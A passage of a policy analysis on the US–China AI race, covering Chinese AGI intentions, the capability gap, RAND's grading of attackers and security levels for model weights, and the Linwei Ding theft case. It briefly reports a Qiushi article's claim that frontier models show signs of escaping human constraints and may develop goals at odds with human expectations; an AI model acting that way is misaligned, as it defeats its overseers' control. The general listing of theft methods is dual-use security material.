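Others had money at stake. Scale AI, which prepares training data, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and in January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times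 in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

Companies have cited the race most openly when opposing regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September. A group funded by Meta later ran advertisements with a similar message against state AI laws.

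Nvidia has the opposite interest. It earns more if it can sell to China, and it calls export controls "misguided". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Transformer is also connected to the debate, because its main funder paid for work at two research centres that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy. These interests are a reason to check the claims, and because every side has them, the check has to rely on evidence from China.

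### Does Beijing want AGI first?

The best case that China is pursuing AGI comes from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written in autumn 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank that studies Chinese official documents. China's 2017 AI plan listed "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research targets. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city published measures for pooling computing power, building training data and "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

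These are real commitments, but the argument depends on how one term is translated. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that, like a chatbot, can do many tasks. The Politburo first used it in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's AGI ambitions. The sceptic pointed out that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, then explained the term by contrasting general-purpose systems with specialised ones and did not mention machines that outthink people.

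Jamestown also infers AGI ambitions from documents that never use the term. It concedes that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo did not, but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". It treats the "AI+" plan of August 2025, China's main programme for spreading AI through the economy, as a commitment to "applied AGI", though Transformer notes that the plan never refers to AGI or superintelligence. Such inferences can be right, because officials do not publish everything they want. But anyone using the same method would find AGI ambitions in almost any government's AI strategy.

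China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths" for general AI but sets no budget or date. For comparison, Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy, writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (roughly, "Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI") that the Party leadership wants to seize the "commanding heights" in industrial applications of AI.

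A government racing to AGI would concentrate money and chips on it. China's industry ministry listed AGI as a funding area, but alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were to have data centres of 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but spread it across chips, data, robotics, drones and new materials.

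Private spending shows a similar gap. Alibaba said in early 2025 that it would spend about $52 billion on cloud and AI hardware over three years, or $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the 2026 AI spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at a combined $650 billion. That averages about $160 billion per company, roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly sum.

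Low spending may reflect limited access to chips rather than a lack of interest in AGI, since export controls also keep Chinese companies from buying the best ones. ChinaTalk's believer made this objection, and the sceptic answered it well. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. But they were scattered among small data centres, and many stood idle. A government that badly wanted AGI could have gathered them. A year later, Transformer still found no concerted attempt to do so.

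Several Chinese company founders want AGI and say so. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Others, such as Robin Li of Baidu, thought AGI was far off.

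A state can adopt its companies' ambitions, and China's has more power over its companies than most. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of DeepSeek's success. But ChinaTalk's sceptic noted that Liang and Li had supposedly discussed the government's 2025 work report, which mentions wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones. The sceptic also noted that hardware makers got the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting. Treating a founder's statement as evidence about Beijing, rather than about his company, repeats the error in the beach story, which treated every Chinese scientist and student as part of one operation.

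A simpler explanation than a race to AGI comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Party leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time. That would explain the AI+ plan, the scattered funding and the emphasis on factories. It would also explain Xi's language about winning, because a government can want to lead in AI as it wants to lead in electric cars. Beijing's funding for domestic chips fits both explanations, since China needs chips for its economy and its army whatever it thinks of AGI.

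Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, goes further, concluding that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). That is too strong if it means that nobody in China talks this way. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026), the South China Morning Post reported an academic's warning that China must not lose the AI race. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two count as one sceptical source. Their evidence is easier to check than the FBI's was, though, because it consists mostly of published plans.

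On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

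jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The same post warns that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. The article does not call for slowing down. It asks for room for industry to experiment, for red lines, and for AI that stays under human control, and it blames "individual countries" for round after round of export controls.

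The article weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that nobody near the top takes very powerful AI seriously. A leadership that believes in an intelligence explosion has a motive to get there first and a motive to stop anyone from getting there, and the article is consistent with either. Other official outlets have published less dramatic views. In June, a contributor to Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?") described AI as a new tool of production and said that fears of machines replacing people come from misunderstanding the technology. In February, a scientist argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) for putting safety before speed. An analyst who quotes only one of these pieces could reach very different conclusions depending on which one they choose.

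Three days after the *Qiushi* article, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's short record of the meeting adds little. A government that was racing might also welcome such talks, because it feared accidents or hoped to slow the other side, so the meeting is weak evidence about intent. An agreement that let each side inspect the other's largest data centres would be much stronger evidence.

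The public record up to late 2026 supports a narrower claim than a US–China race to AGI. China's government wants to lead in AI, make its own chips and use AI throughout the economy. It funds some research on general AI, while several leading Chinese companies explicitly aim to build AGI. A secret national AGI project is possible, but a large one would need hundreds of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers, so it would be hard to hide completely. If a few leaders had decided to start one next year, there would be no sign of it yet.

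### How far behind is China?

A gap "in months" usually means the time between the best American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. Estimates have shifted quickly. In May 2024 Schmidt said the United States was two or three years ahead. In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese AI company, said China was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. That June, Sacks put the gap at three to six months. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which compares models across many tests, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

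Epoch AI's figure is the most useful because it comes from a stated method applied to every date. By that figure, Schmidt's estimate appears to have been too high when he gave it. The two men who made the 2025 statements had an interest in the gap looking small. Lee was promoting Chinese AI, and Sacks was arguing against rules that might slow American companies.

Later Chinese accounts are confident but less exact. Yu wrote in May 2026 that leading Chinese teams can often catch up on key technologies, and even overtake, "within 1–2 iteration cycles". He also wrote that these cycles had shrunk from months to weeks since 2024, so this could mean a few weeks or most of a year. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (roughly, "From technological change to global governance"; Zhou, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.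 The rank shows that the model was close to the best, but not how many months behind it was.

**The surprise of DeepSeek.** On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $5.6 million. Many people compared that figure with American companies' entire budgets, although it left out research, salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips.

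People drew opposite lessons from R1's release. Sacks said it proved Trump right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it made export controls more important, while opponents of the controls took it as proof that the controls had failed. R1 was a poor test of them because DeepSeek had used a chip that Nvidia designed to stay just within the 2022 rules, and Washington did not close that gap until October 2023. But R1 did refute the assumption that a shortage of chips would keep Chinese models years behind. Brookings describes several ways Chinese engineers had found to get more out of their chips, such as storing a model's numbers with fewer digits. Distillation of American models may also have contributed to R1's performance, though Brookings considers it only a partial factor.

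Estimates of China's chips have been wrong in both directions. In August 2023 Huawei started selling a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the 2022 export controls were meant to allow. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, which implies about 300,000 of that model alone in 2025. The two figures may differ partly because they counted different things, since Huawei could also assemble chips from parts made in Taiwan that it had stockpiled.

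In the week of R1's release, Wang overstated DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American law barred from China. He put it at about 50,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the total number of chips was about right but that most were weaker versions designed for the Chinese market. The mistake resembles the one about Soviet missile tests in 1958, when a contractor's sources seem to have added shorter-range missiles to the count.

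**Gaps measured from release dates miss unreleased models.** Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally capable model the following January. Outsiders would measure a gap of six months, but the true gap is 12. If Chinese companies kept finished models secret, the measured gap would instead be too large, although most leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download.

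The tests also measure what a single copy of a model can do, not how many copies a country can run. A country with a model that is six months older and a tenth of the computing power may be much more than six months behind in what it can do with AI. The controls on renting chips abroad that took effect in November target the gap in computing power, and may widen it without changing the gap in what each model can do.

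The size of the American lead matters for the argument against regulation. If safety tests delayed each American model by a month and Chinese developers faced no delays, a seven-month lead would fall to six. But China requires companies to obtain a licence before offering a chatbot to the public, and in 2023 Baidu waited months for one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the total effect of safety rules is so small "that even the sign is uncertain". A rule that stopped development for a year would have a much larger effect.

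### What the winner would get

Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He and others who accept this are making at least four assumptions:

1. AI that matches human researchers will quickly improve itself into something far more capable.
2. The country that has it can turn it into military or economic power before others respond.
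3. Rivals cannot copy it, steal it or attack first.
4. The winner stays in control of it.

Each assumption has serious supporters. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. AI already does much of the coding at AI companies, so the first assumption is no longer just speculation.

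The second and third are weaker. New inventions have to pass through design, procurement and production, which AI can speed up but not skip. Some strategists fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon answers that cheap countermeasures would defeat such systems. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. People who expect AI to give lasting control reply that AI, unlike the bomb, could design better versions of itself.

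Aschenbrenner also argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. That depends on the US government wanting to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current one does. If the fourth assumption fails, the country that reaches AGI first only faces the danger sooner.

Someone who gives each of the four assumptions a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give all four together a 24% chance. As with the missile gap, a detailed story can seem more likely than its parts allow. A 24% chance would still be very high for something so important, so the danger deserves attention. But the estimate is also a reason to ask whether a proposed response would help in the other 76% of cases.

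The claim that the winner will dominate for good is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China is three months behind. The closer China follows, the shorter any American advantage is likely to last, unless AI improves so quickly that a lead of a few months is enough to secure lasting dominance. Advocates who make both claims therefore have to assume extremely fast improvement, but few of them say so.

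China's economic planning commission has instead likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and some American planners make the same comparison. Countries gained from those technologies mostly by using them widely, and less by being first. If the comparison is right, a government that put most of its money into reaching AGI first could succeed and still fall behind countries that used AI more widely.

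### How a false claim can come true

Suppose two governments can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 6 and the careful one gets nothing. With these invented numbers, each government does best when both are careful, but neither wants to be careful alone.

A government that thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is racing expects 5 points from care and 4 from racing, so it stays careful. If its advisers persuade it that the chance is 70%, it expects 3 points from care and 3.2 from racing, so it races. Its rival sees this and races too, because racing now earns it 2 points and care earns it none. Each side ends up with 2 points instead of the 10 it would have had if both had stayed careful, and the advisers can point to the rival's behaviour as proof that they were right.

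The result changes if racing alone is worth more than mutual care, say 12 points. Each government then does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so a correct view of China's intentions would not stop the United States. In that case, the argument for racing depends entirely on the claim about stakes. Anyone who believes that the first to reach AGI takes everything, and keeps control of it, has little reason to care what Beijing wants. If racing also raises the risk of losing control of the technology, racing alone may again be worth less than mutual care, and then beliefs about the rival matter a great deal.

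Parts of this mechanism are already visible, and each makes a race to AGI easier to start, though none is itself such a race. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening of the American AI Action Plan, with its reference to a "race to achieve global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers, so by then it valued independence above better hardware. The contributor to *Hongqi Wengao* wrote that foreign pressure would push China to develop its own chips and software.

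Washington did not create the rivalry by itself. China set its goal of leading in AI before American politicians spoke of a race, and Xi called AI a strategic lever in 2018. American companies would also be racing one another if China had no AI industry, and The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* uses the word "racing" only for them. Some Chinese outlets, such as Beijing Review in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), object to the metaphor itself. Beijing Review is a state magazine, so it has reason to want Americans to stop racing whatever the Chinese government plans.

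If Washington wrongly assumes that China is not racing, it could lose its lead and have little time to respond. If it wrongly assumes that China is racing, it may cut corners on safety, give up chances to cooperate and provoke the contest it fears. Some measures make sense either way. Controls on the most advanced chips limit what China's army can do with AI whether or not Beijing believes in AGI, although they also push China to make its own chips. The United States would also give up little by holding talks on keeping humans in charge of weapons. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense only if all three claims are roughly right.

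### What would confirm or refute each claim

An April 2025 ChinaTalk article named one signal of a race: the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources" while changing their tone in public. The tone has begun to change since then, but no such centralisation has appeared. The signs below are similar suggestions for the end of 2027.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
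|---|---|---|
| China's government is trying to reach AGI first | Beijing pools several companies' chips in one project; a national plan gives AGI a budget and a date; leading researchers stop publishing | State money still goes mainly to applications; Beijing accepts inspections of large data centres |
| China is close enough to get there first | A Chinese model matches the best American one within three months, on tests chosen beforehand | The gap stays above 12 months for a year |
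| The first to arrive gains a lasting advantage | The leader's margin grows as AI does more of the research; rivals with similar chips cannot catch up | Rivals keep matching each advance within months |

Outsiders can check most of these claims. Satellites can photograph large data centres, research papers are public, and several groups already test new models within days of their release. The main exception is models that companies keep internal, and both governments would need company records to judge the third claim well.

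Timing matters particularly for the first row. If Beijing starts a national AGI project in 2027, the evidence from 2024 to 2026 would still suggest that it wasn't racing in those years, though officials in Washington will be tempted to say that it was racing all along. The project might be a response to Washington's own.

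## How the threat of model-weight theft is assessed

A state that is behind in AI could steal a leading model's weights instead of training its own model, whether or not it is racing to AGI. Many people who write about AI policy treat such theft as nearly certain. Researchers have studied the capability and methods of possible thieves in detail but have studied their intent much less.

### How RAND graded attackers and defences

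The standard reference is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024. To write it, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers listed 38 methods of attack, which security specialists call attack vectors, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw
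- using stolen or guessed login details
- breaking the system that controls access
- going round the main defences, for example to a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching data or networks that are normally closed to outsiders, for example by wiretap
- getting physical access to buildings or machines
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people

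RAND kept an attack method on its list if it found a successful use against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Readers have to take a few entries on trust, but attackers have already used the great majority of the listed methods.

RAND then defined five grades of attacker, called operational capacities, and five matching security levels. Each attacker can do everything the weaker ones can, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

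| Grade | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the matching defence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Dedicated devices for weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
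| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into hardware, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, eight layers |

The experts judged how likely an attacker of each grade would be to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. This is one of the 38 rows:

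| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

RAND places the defence against an attack method in the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. For bribery that is level 3, so level 3 requires an insider-threat programme and more than one person's approval for sensitive access. Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 across the five grades of attacker, so the defences belong in level 4, which adds a more advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. Nine of the 38 methods score above 1 only for the two highest grades, although RAND's text counts eight. After applying the rule, the researchers adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts.

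### What the scores mean

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A score of 4 for bribery therefore means that a criminal syndicate has an estimated 60 to 80% chance of getting closer to the weights, not of stealing them. The experts also assumed that the target was an average technology company with level 1 security, so the scores overstate the chances against a company with better defences.

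Suppose a theft takes three steps, each with a 70% chance of success. If one failure ends the attempt, the theft succeeds about 34% of the time. But an attacker can try again, and if ten independent operations each have a 20% chance, at least one will succeed about 89% of the time. This is a reason to worry about RAND's cut-off, which treats a 20% chance as low even though the most capable states can each run more than 100 grade 4 operations a year.

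The scores are also rough averages of opinions. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They largely agreed about hackers and criminals but much less about states. Some thought the measures in level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND reported these disagreements, but a reader who looks only at the table will miss them, as officials missed the footnotes in the missile estimates. Nobody has compared the scores with outcomes, because few operations of this kind become public.

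RAND gave several reasons why its scores might be too low. Attackers may have methods that no expert knows about, and sophisticated intrusions often go undetected for years. The scores also date from 2024, before AI was much help to hackers. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026). If that is right, the number of people and dollars in each grade of attacker has become a poor guide to what that attacker can do. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it has some commercial interest in giving this warning, but it also has an interest in playing down what criminals do with its products.

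### Protecting ideas as well as weights

In July 2026 RAND applied the same approach to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identified 44 attack vectors and defined five security levels that build on those for weights.

Stealing a model's weights is very different from stealing an idea because the weights are so large. Those of a leading model can take up terabytes. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A good idea may leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered leaks through people and careless procedures highly feasible even for amateurs.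 The main remedy for such leaks is to divide projects so that few people know everything about them.

Some ideas also stay valuable longer than a model does. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a warning by the US National Security Agency on 2 December that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threaten current encryption. Adversaries already store encrypted messages they cannot yet read, and anyone who obtained such a discovery could use it on those messages for as long as their contents mattered.

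### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3) for protecting model weights. According to Faisal, the newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

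Assessors who cannot see inside a company may miss both good defences and serious gaps, so the company's own account is useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the protections for its most capable models. They are designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is. Anthropic left sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, out of scope, and said that no leading developer could yet stop them.

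RAND's level 3 should stop criminals and insiders, including a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic means the same kind of insider, it falls slightly short of level 3 by its own account, which fits the Financial Times report. The admission is fairly good evidence because it embarrasses the company. But outsiders can't check much of the detail. Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights, but redacted its caveats about six of them without revealing which.

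### From "could" to "will"

RAND's two reports describe the security a company would need if it wanted to stop an attacker of a given grade. RAND wrote in 2024 that its levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left it to others to judge which adversaries and which secrets justify the cost. The experts who scored the attack methods considered whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks of each one, but they assumed that the attacker already wanted the weights.

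RAND's 2024 report urged companies to start investing in security at once in case AI improved quickly. This advice to prepare doesn't depend on a forecast of theft.

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued in "Situational Awareness" that the AI companies' security was so weak that they would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. At that point he was more worried about ideas than about weights. His remedies, such as secure government-style facilities and strict vetting, resemble RAND's highest security level, which calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence.

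Unlike the grains-of-sand theory, Aschenbrenner's forecast had a deadline, which passed in June 2026. Nobody has publicly shown that the leak it predicted occurred. But outsiders would probably not have known, because someone can carry a stolen idea in their head and it can reappear in a Chinese model as an apparently independent discovery. The forecast therefore passes the check for a date but not the one for visible evidence, and the absence of a publicly known leak should lower confidence in it only slightly.

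AI 2027's *Security Forecast* is easier to test. It is part of a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses RAND's grades for attackers and defences. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model in early 2027. Stealing a large file from a particular company leaves more traces than the spread of an idea, and the company's staff might well find out, though the company or the government could keep the theft secret.

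The reports of December 2026 made the same step to a lesser extent. The assessments graded the companies' defences regardless of the attacker, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), like many other reports, named one adversary in its headline. Rosen's own statement was more careful. She said that the companies were well below the security needed against a state as capable as China, which would be true even if China never attacked them.

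The chance of a theft in a given year is the chance that a state tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If the chance of success is 70%, a 10% chance of an attempt gives a 7% chance of theft, and a 90% chance of an attempt gives a 63% chance. RAND's work helps estimate the chance of success but not the chance of an attempt.

A state's chance of stealing the weights is also uncertain. A company at level 3 lacks the defences that RAND's experts thought necessary against a state, but the attack could still fail, and a minority of the experts thought it usually would.

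There are good reasons to think an attempt is likely. A top-priority operation would require a state to rank AI weights among its handful of most important targets, and China's spending on AGI gives little sign that it does. But a standard operation, which costs up to $10 million, may be enough against companies at security level 3. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Even a state that wanted AI only for its factories and army might think theft a bargain, so the forecast doesn't depend on a race to AGI.

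A Chinese developer has less reason to steal weights because it can distil American models through ordinary accounts, download free ones and hire experienced engineers, all with less risk than a break-in. Anthropic argues, in ai.rud.is's summary, that theft is becoming relatively more attractive as companies check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder. This reasoning about incentives is sound, but it is not evidence of attempted theft. If the argument is right, companies that tightened their rules in 2026 should detect more attempts to steal their weights in 2027, provided that they look equally hard in both years.

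### What a thief would need besides the weights

RAND noted that to run a stolen model, a thief must also know its architecture and have computing power. The architecture is the design that determines how the weights fit together. Many employees know it, and an expert may be able to work it out from the weights.

Computing for small-scale misuse is cheap. Holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a criminal group could rent. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, $10,000 buys about 1.5 billion words.

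A stolen copy would also lack some of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs with additional software that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited users because it was unusually good at hacking, and organised a project to secure critical software in the meantime. Someone who stole the weights from either version would have the model without the blocking software.

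A state that wanted to run the stolen model for millions of workers, or use thousands of copies for AI research, would need far more chips than a terrorist group that needs one copy. The controls on chips and on renting them abroad therefore make stolen weights less useful to Beijing but do almost nothing against such a group.

### How fast a stolen model loses value

If Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones and mostly free to download, someone who steals an American model two months after its release and needs another month to get it working gains about four months before an equal model is free. The gain is larger if the company has kept the model for internal use. If Chinese developers will need a year to match it, someone who steals it as soon as it is finished, and also needs a month to get it working, gains about 11 months.

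Training also gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace holds, a model that costs $200 million to train today could be matched for $100 million of computing in eight months and $25 million in two years, so a state that can wait has less reason to steal its weights.

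Two things could make the benefit last longer. The thief can learn some of the ideas that went into the model from its weights and use them in later models. And if the stolen model does useful AI research, it could help the thief build the model's successor, so that a few months' gain grows instead of fading. This would require very capable AI and a great deal of computing power. Aschenbrenner worried most about this situation, and it is more plausible now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

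A stolen model that can help an amateur attack a power grid can still be misused after better models appear. But if free models reach the same ability within a year, protecting its weights only delays the danger. The delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to repair software, as Anthropic's project tried to do.

### What level 4 or 5 would cost

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers were using the model, and some of the necessary hardware did not exist. Level 4 is more practical but still demanding. According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow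 the development of new models.

RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would slow people down. Some insisted that the number of employees with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets researchers work with a model but not copy it would ease the conflict, and RAND already recommends it at level 3.

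Protecting ideas would disrupt a company more than protecting weights, because the ideas are in its employees' heads. At the upper levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel and communication, shielded rooms and government-standard vetting. Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and vetting that treated foreign birth or family ties as a warning sign could push some of them out, as the China Initiative seems to have done with scientists of Chinese descent. Giving people access according to the work they do avoids much of that harm.

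The benefits and drawbacks of level 4 can both be measured in months of lead. Suppose level 4 slows a company's research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose also that a theft would shorten the company's lead by four months, and that level 4 halves the chance of one. Level 4 then saves more lead than it loses only if the yearly chance of theft without it is above 60%. If it slows research by just 2%, the threshold falls to 12%. These figures are invented, but they show that the threshold depends heavily on the slowdown, which nobody seems to have measured.

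The sum leaves out misuse. If a stolen model could help someone kill thousands of people, even a small chance of theft would justify spending a lot to prevent it. People outside the company would bear most of that harm, so a company deciding only for itself would spend too little. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, holds that governments should require the companies to do more, and this is the best argument for her position. It applies most clearly to models with dangerous abilities and only weakly to models that are merely profitable.

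Waiting for proof is also risky, because RAND expects some of the measures to take years. If a company begins work on level 4 only after the first confirmed attempt and needs two years to finish, a 20% yearly chance of theft means a 36% chance that someone will steal its weights before it finishes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies which may eventually need the highest levels start planning the slow parts now, such as buildings, vetting and checks on suppliers. If the threat turns out to be small, the companies will have spent little on planning.

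Several other measures are cheap enough to justify even if the chance of an attempted theft is only a few per cent. A company can keep fewer copies of its weights, cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that store them, and require two people to approve access. If a government orders stricter measures, it could let the order lapse for each model once anyone can download an equally capable one, since there would be little left to protect.

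## What has been taken from AI companies, and how

As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading AI model. The publicly known thefts and leaks involved plans for supercomputers, staff discussions, the weights of two lesser models, and millions of answers collected from chatbots.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. In spring 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

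The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories, all covering hardware or software for running AI rather than model weights. A competitor could use the files to build a better machine for training models, but would still have to train the models.

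Around June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

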